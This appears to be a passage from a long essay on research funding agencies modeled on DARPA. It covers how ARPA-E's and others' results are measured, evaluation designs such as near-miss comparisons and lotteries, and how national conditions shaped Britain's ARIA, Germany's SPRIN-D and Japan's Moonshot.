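The prediction about aliens, program managers who moved into a field from another one, is easier to test. DARPA alone has employed hundreds of program managers, so the test does not have to wait for another ARPA. A researcher with access to DARPA's personnel records could compare aliens with managers who stayed in the field they trained in, but would have to allow for the possibility that DARPA gave the two groups different kinds of programs.

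## Measuring results despite long delays and no comparison group

Researchers cannot test predictions about what makes an ARPA succeed unless they know which ARPAs have succeeded. Russell admits in Issues in Science and Technology that nobody is sure how to measure their impact. When Arati Prabhakar ran DARPA, she told a National Academies committee that there are "no viable metrics for judging success" at an agency that seeks transformational innovations.

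An ARPA's results are hard to measure for four reasons. Its big successes are rare, so a short record depends heavily on luck. Those successes take decades to appear, and other organizations usually contributed to them. Finally, nobody can observe what would have happened without the agency, or if someone else had spent its money.

The National Academies illustrate the delay with the history of information storage, comparing technologies by performance per dollar. Around 1970 magnetic disks seemed about to overtake printed paper, but they improved only modestly for the next 15 years. Magnetic tape seemed to have leveled off by the mid-1980s. Both had passed paper by the mid-1990s, after more than 40 years of development. Punch cards had also looked promising at first but never caught up. An evaluator in 1985 could easily have dismissed tape and disks along with punch cards.

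Christian Macedonia, a former DARPA program manager, sets a strict counterfactual test in The Learning Agency's *Lessons on ARPA "Failures"*. He said that almost every DARPA program achieves something, but that a program has failed if the National Science Foundation or the National Institutes of Health would have got the same results with the same money. This is the right question, but nobody can rerun a finished program at another agency to answer it.

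### Shared credit for the internet

The internet, DARPA's best-known success, shows how hard it is to divide credit. The ARPANET split data into small packets and routed each one separately through the network. Paul Baran, at the RAND Corporation, and Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, had each worked out this idea independently in the 1960s. Robert Kahn and Vinton Cerf, who designed the internet's protocols, drew on a French network called CYCLADES. In the 1980s the National Science Foundation built the network that connected most American universities, and Tim Berners-Lee invented the World Wide Web at CERN, the European physics laboratory.

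ARPA paid for a large and early part of this work. But Davies's laboratory had a small packet network running by about 1970, so something like the internet would probably have appeared without ARPA. In that case, ARPA brought it forward by some number of years and influenced its design. The value of ARPA's contribution depends almost entirely on that number of years, which nobody knows.

Several organizations can also each claim full credit for the same technology, such as the internet. If five funders each count a technology worth $100 billion, the benefits claimed in their annual reports will total $500 billion.

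Credit is also hard to divide among programs within an agency. The National Academies, drawing on Fuchs, point out that no single program produced the early internet, GPS or self-driving vehicles. Over a long time, DARPA built up communities of researchers working on technologies that depended on one another, so it is unclear how many programs should count as hits when one of these technologies succeeds.

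### How little a short record shows

Even if everyone agreed on what counts as a success, there would be very few. Russell puts the success rate at 5 to 30 percent of programs, and Reinhardt, quoted on Marginal Revolution, puts it at 5 to 10 percent. They may define success differently, and a slightly looser definition could easily double the rate.

Suppose an agency has finished 20 programs and none has succeeded. If the programs are independent and each has the same chance of success, *p*, the probability of this record is (1 − *p*)²⁰. The table gives this probability, the equivalent for 50 programs, and the average cost per success if each program costs $30 million.

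| True hit rate | Chance of no hits in 20 programs | Chance of no hits in 50 programs | Average cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 36% | 8% | $600 million |
| 10% | 12% | 0.5% | $300 million |
| 30% | Under 0.1% | Practically zero | $100 million |

Twenty failures nearly rule out a hit rate of 30 percent, but are quite compatible with 5 percent and not very surprising at 10 percent. A legislator who started out thinking the three rates equally likely should end up about 75 percent confident that the rate is 5 percent and 25 percent confident that it is 10 percent. Even a 5 percent hit rate could be a bargain, since a technology that transforms an industry can easily be worth more than $600 million.

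Comparing two agencies takes many more programs. A standard formula gives the number that each of them needs:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the agencies' true hit rates. The value 1.96 sets a 5 percent risk of finding a difference where there is none, and 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of detecting a real one. For hit rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 programs per agency. An agency that starts five programs a year, roughly ARPA-E's pace, would need 86 years to start that many, and the last ones would then need time to mature. Telling 5 percent from 30 percent would take only about 33 programs per agency, which could be started in under seven years.

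These numbers are right only if both agencies tackle equally hard problems, evaluators can recognize a hit, and programs succeed or fail independently. The last condition is doubtful, because programs at one agency share a director and a budget and often pursue the same fashionable idea. If they tend to succeed or fail together, the comparison needs even more programs. Counting hits also gives a useful artificial arm the same weight as the internet. An evaluator could compare the total value of the results instead, but Azoulay and colleagues note that returns to innovation are very unevenly distributed, so one lucky program could decide the comparison.

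Still, Congress can reasonably act on evidence from fewer than 430 programs, because it has to set a budget every year whatever the evidence. The 430 figure is a standard for researchers who want to publish a finding.

### The 2017 assessment of ARPA-E

With so few hits to count, evaluators of ARPA-E have mostly relied on results that appear sooner, such as publications, patents and private investment. The National Academies' 2017 assessment covered six years of operations but only about three years of completed projects. It judged a full benefit-cost analysis infeasible with the data available.

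The committee that assessed ARPA-E found no signs that the agency was failing or on the way to failing, and said it did not need reform. The committee also said that an assessment this early can support strong conclusions only if an agency is in an extreme situation, such as doing very badly. The favorable findings therefore mainly showed that ARPA-E was not doing very badly. The committee saw clear signs of progress toward the agency's goals but could not yet tell whether any of the technologies would be transformational. It warned that pressing ARPA-E for quick successes could do real harm.

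For the committee, Anna Goldstein compared ARPA-E's awards with those of two other Department of Energy offices. The Office of Science funds basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE) funds more applied work.

| | ARPA-E | Office of Science | EERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awards with at least one publication | 44% | 27% | 18% |
| Awards with at least one patent | 13% | 2% | 5% |
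| Award money per patent | $8.2 million | $18.1 million | $28.4 million |

ARPA-E's lead in publications came partly from its larger and longer awards. After Goldstein adjusted for this, ARPA-E's researchers published at the same rate as those at the Office of Science, though still more than EERE's. Larger and longer awards don't explain the lead in patents as easily. Compared with EERE's awardees, ARPA-E's had three times the odds of receiving at least one patent, and other patents were more likely to cite theirs.

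In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) examined which of nearly 4,000 department awards led to both a publication and a patent. The department made these awards in fiscal 2010 through 2015, mostly to businesses and universities. In the working-paper version, Goldstein and Narayanamurti estimated that the odds of producing both were at least five times as high for ARPA-E awards as for similar awards. But this study and the committee's analysis share an author and probably many of the same awards, so neither independently confirms the other.

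These comparisons also have limits that a larger sample would not remove. The Office of Science does not exist to produce patents, so its low patent rate is not a failure. Two awards can match in size, length and type of recipient even though one team has a much better idea. Patent counts also reflect some teams' work better than others', since an established company may prefer to keep an invention secret. ARPA-E's established firms looked less productive than its universities and startups, but the committee doubted that patents, papers and outside funding captured what the established firms had achieved.

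Publications can also show whether an agency draws researchers into a new field. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* (Popp, Gregoire-Zawilski and colleagues, 2026) compared scientists who received grants from the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation with similar scientists who did not. After funding, the grantees' papers moved closer to the topic of the grant, and ARPA-E had the largest effect. This is one of the better signs that an ARPA changes what researchers study, although scientists who already wanted to change direction may have been more likely to apply.

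### What happened to ARPA-E's first startups

Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020), in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, followed 25 startups that ARPA-E funded in 2010. They compared them with other American clean-technology companies founded between 2005 and 2010, for a total of 1,287 firms. Some of these other companies had received money that year from EERE, the Energy Department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy. Others had applied to ARPA-E and been rejected, but had appeared on a public list of applicants the agency had "encouraged."

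From 2011 through 2014, the ARPA-E startups filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies. This estimate adjusts for company age, field, earlier patents and earlier venture capital, and its margin of error runs from 1.5 to 3.2 times. Rejected applicants and EERE's startups had no such advantage, so receiving government money or being the kind of company that applies is not enough to explain the result.

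The business results were less impressive. The ARPA-E startups did not do measurably better than similar companies at raising venture capital through 2017, surviving through 2019, or reaching a sale or stock market listing. After 2010, 52 percent of them raised venture capital, compared with 40 percent of other clean-technology startups, but the difference was within the margin of error. The margin of error for the amount raised ran from 30 percent less than similar companies to five times as much. A sample of 25 companies is too small to rule out a commercial effect from the awards.

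*ARPA-E* (2017), by the Washington think tank ITIF, had reported that firms with ARPA-E funding raised more private capital than other clean-energy startups. The findings may not conflict, because more than half of the 25 startups had venture capital before their award and would probably have raised more than average without it.

The rejected applicants raised venture capital at roughly a tenth of the rate of comparable companies that had not applied. The companies ARPA-E funded therefore look excellent beside the rejected applicants, but ordinary when compared with the rest of the industry. ARPA-E may attract companies with unusually risky plans and help the ones it funds catch up, or it may simply be good at identifying weak applicants. Goldstein and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart.

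The rejected companies are also an imperfect comparison group. The public list covered only 18 percent of the 565 applications that ARPA-E turned down in its first funding rounds. Applicants had agreed to be listed partly to find partners, and companies with plenty of investors presumably had less need for that, so the list probably contained too many companies that were short of money. The year was also unusual, because venture capitalists had just pulled out of clean technology and the government was spending heavily to stimulate the economy.

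The patent result is also hard to interpret. ARPA-E celebrates patents, and its program directors can change or end a team's award. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that directors may get more patents simply by encouraging teams to file them. A company's patent count could then grow faster than its number of inventions.

### The 2026 evaluation

In August 2026 the National Academies published a second evaluation of ARPA-E, which Congress had requested in 2020. Companies that won ARPA-E awards later had more patents and follow-on funding than rejected applicants, according to Lowry. This agrees with what Goldstein and colleagues found for the first startups ARPA-E funded. But those startups looked better against rejected applicants than against any other comparison group, and the winners' lead may partly reflect ARPA-E's skill at choosing them.

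ARPA-E has spent $4 billion, and its projects have since attracted over $20 billion from other sources and produced more than 1,400 patents, Grist reported. Private equity investors supplied $15.2 billion, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*. The $20 billion is money that other people invested, so it should not be read as a fivefold return on ARPA-E's spending. Some of them would have invested in the same companies anyway, and they may still lose their money. Natron Energy, which had an ARPA-E grant for sodium-ion batteries, announced a $1.4 billion factory in 2024 but could not find investors for it and shut down in 2025.

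The evaluators also found that after about 40 percent of grants, other companies entered the field and tried to copy the technology. This could be an important benefit that patents and investment in the original company do not measure. It could also mean that ARPA-E's directors choose fields that are about to become popular, and that many of the imitators would have entered anyway.

The committee recommended reliable funding for ARPA-E. It also wanted Congress to triple the annual budget of SCALEUP, which helps earlier awardees get closer to the market, from about $40 million to $120 million. The National Academies (2026) disclosed that ARPA-E paid for the evaluation and that two committee members had conflicts of interest. One advises a firm that invests in clean-energy startups, some of which ARPA-E has funded, and the other supervises laboratory staff who receive ARPA-E funding. People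 who know this field well often have such ties, so the conflicts do not discredit the findings, but they are a reason to make the underlying data public.

Better data has been slow to arrive. In 2017 the first committee urged ARPA-E to link each program's technical goals to the agency's mission and to follow its teams for at least ten years after their funding ended. Nine years later the second committee still asked for better measurement of the agency's broader effects. Also in 2026, the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Audit* examined how well ARPA-E was enforcing the rule that awardees manufacture their inventions substantially in the United States. It found that the agency had not validated the data awardees reported about the use of their inventions.

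### Evaluation designs

An agency can measure its results better if it plans the evaluation before choosing projects. It can use each of the designs below to answer a smaller question within about a decade, though none of them measures the rate of breakthroughs.

| Design | What it can show | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Near-miss applicants | The effect of an award on projects close to the funding line | Managers place favorites just above the line and weak projects just below |
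| Partial lottery | The effect of an award on proposals good enough to enter the draw | Officials repeat the draw until a favorite wins |
| Randomized terms for managers | Whether longer terms lead to better programs | The agency extends the contracts of its best short-term managers |
| Randomized review frequency | Whether closer supervision improves projects | Managers keep calling the teams they are supposed to leave alone |
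| Forecasts recorded in advance | Whether managers know how risky their projects are | Managers set vague targets, or predict failure to look bold |
| Intelligible failure | Whether others can use what a failed project learned | The agency describes every failure as a lesson |

Comparing winners with near misses works best at an agency that ranks proposals and funds them in order until the money runs out. The last winner and the first loser are nearly alike, so a later difference between them, averaged over many such pairs, probably comes from the award. ARPA-E has no such cutoff because its program directors often overrule the reviewers' scores. It could create one, without reducing the directors' freedom, if each director ranked the proposals on any grounds they chose before learning how many the budget would cover.

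In a partial lottery, a director would fund the clearly strong proposals, reject the clearly weak ones, and draw lots among the rest. Because chance decides which proposals in this last group get money, an evaluator can compare the funded ones with the unfunded ones and separate the effect of the money from the director's skill at choosing. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery among eligible applicants for small exploratory grants.

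The required sample is also manageable for results that appear early. Suppose 15 percent of borderline teams attract further funding without an award and 25 percent do with one. The same formula then gives a sample of about 250 winners and 250 losers. If five programs a year fund ten projects each, and half of the awards go through the draw, the agency would have enough winners in ten years.

Directors would have a serious objection to a lottery because they choose projects to complement one another, and a lottery might pick three versions of the same battery. An agency could solve most of this problem by drawing lots within each technical approach. Applicants who lose may also find money elsewhere, so the study would measure the effect of an ARPA award compared with whatever else was available. For a government deciding whether to fund an ARPA, this is more useful than a comparison with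 no funding.

Besides managers' terms, Azoulay and colleagues suggest varying the frequency of reviews, the duration of projects and the amount of funding. Review frequency is probably the easiest to randomize, because an agency has many more projects than managers. But changing only the formal reviews might make little difference. In SWITCHES, an ARPA-E program on power electronics, each project had ten or more contacts a year with the program director and staff, including quarterly reviews. An experiment would have to limit the calls and site visits too. It would also need a measure of success other than the manager's rating.

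Forecasts cost less than any of these experiments. Before a project starts, the manager writes down a target, a date, and the probability of reaching the target by then. If a manager gives 50 projects a 20 percent chance each, about 10 should succeed, and anything from 5 to 15 would be unremarkable. An agency can also score each forecast by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.04 if the project fails and 0.64 if it succeeds. A lower average is better, and over many projects a manager does best by giving honest probabilities.

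But managers influence the results they are predicting. A manager could neglect a project after forecasting its failure, or lower the target halfway through. ARPA-E's directors revise milestones constantly, often for good reasons, so someone other than the manager would have to judge each project against its original target. An agency could also forecast every project's result correctly and still have picked the wrong problems.

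### Intelligible failure

Russell's broader proposal is "intelligible failure," meaning failure that an agency can learn from. He distinguishes technical failures, in which a project takes a sensible risk and does not work, from mistakes. An agency with no technical failures may be making the mistake of taking too little risk. He wants ARPAs to collect managers' predictions, examine afterwards what went right and wrong, and use the results to test beliefs about how an ARPA should work.

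Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA program manager who helped launch HSARPA, said researchers rarely publish data that show conclusively why a project did not work. They have little incentive to "fail comprehensively," as he calls it, and no obvious place to publish such data, The Learning Agency reports. Funders can then unknowingly pay for the same failed approach again.

Suppose a team aims for a battery at $100 per kilowatt-hour and reaches $300. If the team reports only that it missed its target, the next program director learns almost nothing. If it also reports that the raw materials alone cost $150 per kilowatt-hour, the director knows that better manufacturing can't bring the design down to $100, but that it may be worth trying again if the price of those materials falls by two-thirds. Such a record also addresses DARPA's worry that long memories discourage new attempts, because it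 includes what would have to change for the old conclusion to no longer hold.

Intelligible failure can become an excuse. Russell told The Learning Agency that "the only real failure is failure we learned nothing from," but almost any team can claim to have learned something. An outsider can check whether anyone used the lesson. Decent evidence includes a later program that changed its design because of an earlier failure or a company that dropped a hopeless approach, but not the number of reports in an archive.

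### What to ask after 3, 10 and 20 years

After three years, an overseer can fairly ask how an ARPA is working but not what it has achieved, because its first three-year projects will probably still be running. The overseer can ask whether ordinary funders would have supported the same programs, whether managers have recorded targets and forecasts, and whether the agency is keeping data on applicants it rejected. These records are easy to start early and very hard to reconstruct later. The overseer can also examine hiring by then. The 2026 evaluation found that ARPA-E had shifted toward late-career recruits and people from the national laboratories, a change an overseer could notice long before it affected any technology.

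After ten years, the overseer can ask for a comparison of funded teams with rejected applicants on the outcomes the agency chose at the start. The agency should also be able to show how accurate its forecasts were and name some failures that changed what other people did. A lack of breakthroughs would still mean little. At five programs a year, perhaps 25 would have finished, and if each had a 5 percent chance of a breakthrough, there would be more than a one-in-four chance that none produced one. It would be much more worrying if the funded teams had done no better than the rejected applicants.

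After 20 years, about 50 programs would be at least ten years old. If the agency's hit rate were 5 percent, the chance of no hits among those 50 would be only 8 percent, though some hits might take longer to become visible. By then it is fair to ask for at least one technology in wide use, with an honest account of what the agency added and who else paid for it. If there is none, the agency's supporters should have to explain why it deserves more time. ARPA-E will be 20 years old in 2029. Fervo, a geothermal company that ARPA-E has supported since at least 2019, went public in 2026 and is making deals to power Google's data centers, but it also relies on drilling methods that the oil and gas industry developed.

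## Fit with research and industry outside the United States

Fervo could borrow its drilling methods because the United States has a large oil and gas industry. An ARPA gets a lot of this kind of help from the economy around it. A foreign agency could follow all of DARPA's rules and still get worse results because its country has fewer researchers, companies or investors.

### What DARPA draws on at home

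DARPA relies on research that other agencies pay for. In *Visions of ARPA*, Mansfield and Owen's 2020 collection of essays on how Britain's planned version should work, the physicist Richard Jones points out that DARPA received $2.9 billion of the $121 billion the federal government spent on research and development in 2015. For every dollar DARPA spent, other agencies spent about $40. Their money trains researchers and produces the unfinished ideas that program managers look for. In a country with little basic research, a manager would have to pay for the science first, and a three-year program would be more likely to end in papers than in a prototype.

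DARPA can also choose among many capable performers. Besides universities and defense contractors, Jones mentions contract laboratories such as SRI International, which have no direct British counterpart. Windham (2019) explains in *Some Questions about the DARPA Model* that a DARPA program often pays several teams to try different approaches. A small country may have only one good team in a field. The program manager then has nothing to compare it with and can hardly threaten to stop its funding, because that would end the program. If the country has good universities but few technology companies, many of the results will stay in the laboratory.

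Private investors often take over funding when DARPA's money runs out. American venture capital grew quickly after 1979, when new rules let pension funds invest in riskier businesses. Without such investors, a startup with a working prototype tends to close, sell itself early or move abroad. Even the United States has lacked such investors in some fields. William Bonvillian told British MPs that ARPA-E's planners had assumed venture capitalists would pick up its technologies, but those investors pulled out of energy in 2009, according to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *A new UK research funding agency* (2020). He advised the MPs to study ARPA-E as well as DARPA because the British agency, like ARPA-E, would have no procurement budget behind it.

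Few governments can match the Pentagon as a buyer. In 2017–18 Britain's Ministry of Defence spent £22 billion on procurement, while the US Department of Defense had $147 billion. An agency without a public buyer has to favor technologies that somebody else will pay for, which are often the ones investors already like.

DARPA's managers also need jobs they can leave and return to. Peter Highnam, then DARPA's deputy director, told the MPs that professors tend to come just after getting tenure. He himself had come from an oil and gas exploration company. In a country where three years away can end a career, an agency will mostly attract officials, people close to retirement, and professors who insist on keeping their laboratories.

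An agency can make up for some of what its country lacks by hiring managers from abroad and paying foreign teams. DARPA does this too, and has funded Andre Geim, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on graphene at the University of Manchester. Foreign investors can replace domestic ones, though this causes political problems. Government purchasing is the hardest to replace, since no foreign government will buy British prototypes to help ARIA.

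### The arguments over a British DARPA

The Conservative Party promised a British agency in its 2019 election campaign, with £800 million over five years. Most supporters thought Britain did excellent research but was bad at turning it into products. David Willetts, a former science minister, wrote in Mansfield and Owen's collection that "the problem is with the D not the R." By his figures, papers from British public research grants had more than twice the world average citation impact. Julia King, an engineer and member of the House of Lords, thought companies had lost touch with this research as they closed their own laboratories. She wanted program managers to connect university scientists with possible users. A parliamentary inquiry also found risk aversion and limited commercialization in the existing system, according to Research Professional News' *Science and Technology Committee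 urges review of how UKRI can operate*.

Willetts also worked out how large the agency should be. Britain's economy was about a fifth the size of America's, and the share of it spent on public research was about half as large, so a proportionate DARPA would have a tenth of the American budget, or about £250 million a year. ARIA ended up close to this, with about £1 billion over five years. But a prototype costs about as much to test in Britain as in the United States, so an agency with a tenth of the money can afford only about a tenth of the programs.

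The lack of a buyer was the most serious objection. Nancy Rothwell and Luke Georghiou of the University of Manchester wrote that Britain had no "large and technologically adventurous defence sector." The government already had a scheme that paid companies to develop products for public bodies, but it had rarely led to purchases, because the officials who held the budgets did not want to take risks. Tim Bradshaw, who leads an association of research universities, proposed that the public sector spend 5 percent of its £284 billion procurement budget on innovative products, which would create a market of about £14 billion a year. He admitted that official reports had recommended similar reforms since 2003, with little effect. A quota would also tempt officials to relabel ordinary purchases as innovative.

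Rothwell and Georghiou suggested a cheaper way to get some of the benefits of an ARPA. They distinguished scientific risk, that an idea will not work, from innovation risk, that nobody will turn a working idea into a product. Universities could take more scientific risks if the government increased the block grants they can spend as they choose. Geim's graphene work, for example, grew out of what he called Friday evening experiments, which usually had no formal funding. On this view, Britain needed an ARPA mainly to address innovation risk, which is also where the lack of a buyer matters most.

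William Schneider, a member of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, welcomed the plan in his foreword but called earlier attempts to copy DARPA "unblemished by success." He thought other Energy Department laboratories could probably have achieved as much as ARPA-E with similar funding. In the same volume, Bonvillian repeats his more favorable view of ARPA-E. His view depends less on whether the agency has produced technology on DARPA's scale.

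The contributors also disagreed about where to place the agency. In 2018 the government had merged most of its research funders into UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), partly to end duplication. Jo Johnson, who had been science minister during the reform, feared that a separate agency would bring back the old problems. But Research Professional News' *New agency must work ‘freely and fluidly’* reports that Ottoline Leyser, UKRI's chief executive, said the agency could work effectively within UKRI only if the government gave UKRI more autonomy. HSARPA's experience inside a larger directorate supports her caution.

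In February 2021 the Commons committee suggested that the agency might work best outside UKRI. It complained that the government had not explained what the agency was for and called the agency "a brand in search of a product," as reported in Times Higher Education's *Ministers must set out remit of 'high risk' research funder* (2021). The committee thought most of these questions would be easier to answer if the agency had a clear client, probably a government department. It wanted the government to wait 10 to 15 years for results, according to Computer Weekly.

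The government made ARIA independent but did not give it a client. Ilan Gur, its first chief executive, defended the broad mandate in evidence to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). He said former colleagues at DARPA had doubted whether Britain had enough researchers willing to do high-risk work, and whether ARIA could attract the right ones as programme directors. One recruit, the virologist Nathan Wolfe, moved his family from Stanford because he could think of no other agency that would let him pursue his idea. This is good evidence that a new agency can recruit managers from abroad, but weaker evidence that Britain has enough teams for them to fund, since Gur was describing his own agency two years into its first programmes.

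One ARIA program, which aims to make AI hardware a thousand times cheaper and more energy-efficient, also shows where customers may come from. Gur explained in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA)* (2024) that the program director chose this figure after talking to AI companies and the operators of the world's largest data centers. They told him, in effect, how big an improvement would make the industry reconsider its investments. A military customer gives DARPA this kind of advice, and ARIA got it for free. But these companies would also be the obvious buyers of a successful chip, or of the startup that designed it, and most of the largest are American.

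### American partners and British inventions

Matt Clifford, then ARIA's chair, told the Lords that a successful hardware program would need "a lot of capital that ARIA does not have." ARIA would have to find other funders to take over. The British government has admitted that companies struggle to raise domestic money at this stage. In its response to MPs, printed in the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Investing in the UK economy* (2026), it said the state-owned British Business Bank had invested over £600 million in growing companies since October 2025. ARIA has looked abroad, and by September 2026 most of its activation partners were American.

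At the September hearing, Lord Drayson told Gur's successor, Kathleen Fisher, that he worried ARIA's partners would become "acquisition partners." He thought Britain failed to build businesses from its discoveries, though it had no trouble attracting investment in them, and he cited a Lords report on science companies that had left the country. Fisher replied that she did not see this as "a huge risk." The partners have to invest all the money in Britain, and she said they could help companies survive the period when research often fails to become a product. She added that keeping companies in the country was not ARIA's responsibility alone, Times Higher Education reported.

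Fisher's condition deals with only part of Drayson's fear. An investor can spend every pound in Britain for five years and then sell the company to a buyer in California. But Drayson's remedy, a preference for British investors, could leave some companies without money or expert help. Neither offered figures on how often either problem occurs.

Li and Nanda (2026) provide some evidence from biotechnology in *UK biotech acquisitions*, which examined about 10,000 venture-backed startups in six countries between 2006 and 2025. British startups were not sold unusually often. Foreign companies bought a high share of those sold, but mainly because most of the world's buyers are outside Britain. If Britain had 5 percent of the companies able to buy a biotech startup, and buyers ignored borders, foreign companies would make 95 percent of the purchases of British startups.

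Li and Nanda also found that where more capital was available, more startups went public, but more were also acquired. Extra British money for growing companies might therefore produce more successful companies without reducing foreign takeovers much. The finding is a correlation, and it comes from an industry where large drug companies routinely buy startups, so it may not apply to computer chips or new materials. Still, it weakens the idea that ARIA could keep inventions in Britain simply by choosing British investors.

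Selling a British company to a foreign buyer doesn't move everything abroad. The founders and early employees may keep their laboratory in Britain or use their money from the sale to start another company. Britain loses much more if the buyer closes the British site, but a count of acquisitions doesn't show whether that happened.

Two weeks after the hearing, ARIA's *Building on what works and going further* (2026) announced five new activation partners. One, Open Athena (2026), had worked only with American researchers and was opening a London office. It will lend engineers to ARIA's teams to build and openly release scientific models and datasets. Nobody can take an open model away in the way Drayson feared, but British companies will have no special right to it.

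In September 2026 the British government was considering an exit tax on companies spun out of university research, according to Research Agenda. The tax might keep some companies in Britain, but founders who expected to pay it could set up abroad from the start.

### ARIA's dependence on UKRI and the main research cities

Fisher told the peers that an agency like ARIA could not exist without one like UKRI, which pays for basic research and for the long-term scientific infrastructure ARIA uses. A government that paid for ARIA by cutting UKRI would damage both. The damage to ARIA would appear slowly, because it could draw for years on ideas and people that UKRI had already funded. Willetts had warned in 2020 that researchers' chances of winning a grant for curiosity-driven work were already very low.

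ARIA also depends on how universities employ people. King pointed out that British universities were not used to large grants that start quickly and can suddenly stop. They would have to hire researchers for each project and then dismiss them. She thought universities would need core funding for staff who could move between projects. Without it, good researchers might not apply, or a programme director might hesitate to end a project because several people would lose their jobs.

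ARIA's money is concentrated in London, Oxford and Cambridge partly because the agency depends on existing research. A director who wants the best team will usually look where earlier funders built up the best laboratories. Jones had already called the geographical concentration of British research unhealthy. Fisher plans to change who ARIA hires, which may help if the new directors know other universities better, but it will not quickly create laboratories elsewhere.

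Cities outside the southeast could offer customers instead. Rothwell and Georghiou estimated that British local government spent around £100 billion a year on purchases. Manchester's researchers were working with the agency responsible for major roads to see whether graphene could make road surfaces more resistant to potholes. A programme director who wanted to test a new road material would have a good reason to go to Manchester even without a regional quota.

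### Germany, Japan and the European Union

Britain's main difficulty is finding buyers and later investors. Germany has large industrial companies and strong universities, but its Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, SPRIN-D, ran into legal obstacles soon after it was founded in 2019. To fund a project, it often had to set up a subsidiary and lend the subsidiary money, and several ministries could delay its decisions. Annual budgets made it hard to save money for a project that started late, and federal pay limits made it hard to recruit from industry. A law that took effect at the end of 2023 relaxed many of these rules. SPRIN-D can now take stakes in companies with less outside approval, carry over part of its budget and pay higher salaries.

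German law could not remove the European Union's limits on state aid, which are limits on subsidies that might distort competition. Without special approval, a government can generally pay for only up to half of a large company's industrial research and a quarter of its later development, though it can pay more for small firms. ARPA-E usually pays a much larger share. Willetts thought some of DARPA's dealings with companies would probably have broken the European rules.

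SPRIN-D's competitions usually avoid EU limits on subsidies by buying research as a service at a market price. Several teams work on the same problem, and the agency drops some after each stage. The method works well when the agency can describe the problem in advance, but less well when a manager has a hunch about one company. Germany's experience is encouraging because the country fixed much of what was wrong in only four years. Legal rules are probably the easiest national condition to change.

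Careers were a bigger obstacle in Japan. In 2013 Hiroyuki Hatada, the Washington representative of NEDO, a Japanese funder of industrial technology, asked about apparent paradoxes in how DARPA works. Windham's answers depend heavily on American conditions. For example, DARPA's leaders find managers by asking colleagues for names, and professors can take leave to join. Large Japanese companies traditionally expected employees to stay until retirement, and a senior professor often had authority over a whole group of younger academics. A 40-year-old program manager would need considerable courage to end such a professor's project.

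The Japanese government launched ImPACT, a program inspired by DARPA, in 2014, with ¥55 billion for about five years. Program managers could design their own programs and choose the researchers, a break with Japanese practice. Its successor, Moonshot, has more layers of management. The government sets goals for 2050, such as a large quantum computer that can correct its own errors. A program director oversees each goal and has several project managers below them.

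Most project managers in Japan's Moonshot program are senior researchers who keep their university posts and do part of the research themselves. Nobody has to leave a job, which avoids the mobility problem, and other professors will probably listen to these managers. But the arrangement separates funder from performer less than the ARPA model does. Managers who take part in a project are poorly placed to judge it and have less reason to look for a rival approach that might make their own work obsolete.

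The European Innovation Council can draw on researchers and companies across the EU, and has a budget of about €10 billion for 2021 to 2027, most of which goes to startups. Its program managers serve limited terms and can propose topics and bring funded teams together. But outside experts score the proposals. In calls on a set topic, a manager can help choose a balanced group from the proposals that score well enough, while in open calls selection follows the ranking. ARPA-E's program directors have much more freedom to overrule the scores.

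In his 2024 report on European competitiveness, Mario Draghi complained that EU officials rather than top scientists mostly led the council's program for early-stage technology. He put its 2024 budget at only €256 million. The limits on managers are understandable, because the council spends money from 27 countries, and a government whose applicants lose will accept a low score more easily than the opinion of one official from a neighboring country. Pooling money may therefore give an agency more good teams to consider but less freedom in choosing among them.

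### Choices for a small country

A country much smaller than Britain can't expect to have good performers, investors and buyers in every field, but it could specialize in a field where it already has them. From 1979 Denmark subsidized wind turbines that a national test station had approved. The subsidy brought manufacturers customers, the station gave them technical advice, and Denmark's Vestas became one of the world's largest turbine makers. Denmark did this without an ARPA, but an ARPA could similarly help a specialized country by supplying new designs for an existing market.

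A specialized agency's managers can no longer look for neglected areas across all of technology, and its record depends on one field. The fair test after 20 years is whether the country leads that field among countries that started from a similar position. Almost any specialized agency would look bad if it were judged by breakthroughs across all of science.

Pooling money reduces the role of luck, because a joint agency can start more programs. If each program has a 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, a country that can afford only one program a year has a 35 percent chance of getting none in ten years. Five such countries that pooled their money would almost certainly get at least one in the same period.

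A breakthrough from a jointly funded ARPA may benefit one member country much more than the others. The European Space Agency handles this problem by placing contracts in each member country roughly in proportion to what that country contributes. An ARPA with the same rule could not simply pick the best teams. Without the rule, members would have to count a success in a neighboring country as partly their own, which their finance ministries might not accept for long.

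The third choice is to let technology leave the country, which is more defensible than it may seem. In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators had kept only about 2 percent of the value of their innovations, with most of the rest going to consumers. British patients benefit from a new drug, and British companies from a cheaper chip, whoever owns the manufacturer.

This is also an argument against having an ARPA. Britain has about 3 percent of the world economy, so if users everywhere benefit equally, about 97 percent of those benefits go abroad. British users would also benefit if Americans had paid for the invention. A government that cares only about its own citizens should therefore fund a program only if nobody else would have done so for years, or if enough of the jobs, skills and tax revenue will stay in the country. A smaller country would get an even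 lower share of the benefits, and may well do better to spend the money on adopting foreign technology.

ARIA has not quite decided how it wants to be judged. Gur described its purpose to MPs as "a global ambition, but obviously a dedication to benefiting the future of the UK." If its hardware program leads to a much cheaper AI chip that an American company owns and makes in Taiwan, ARIA will have met its global ambition but perhaps not its commitment to the UK. The government should say before then whether that would count as a success, because afterwards supporters and critics will each choose the standard that suits them.

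## Philanthropic and private funders that use program managers

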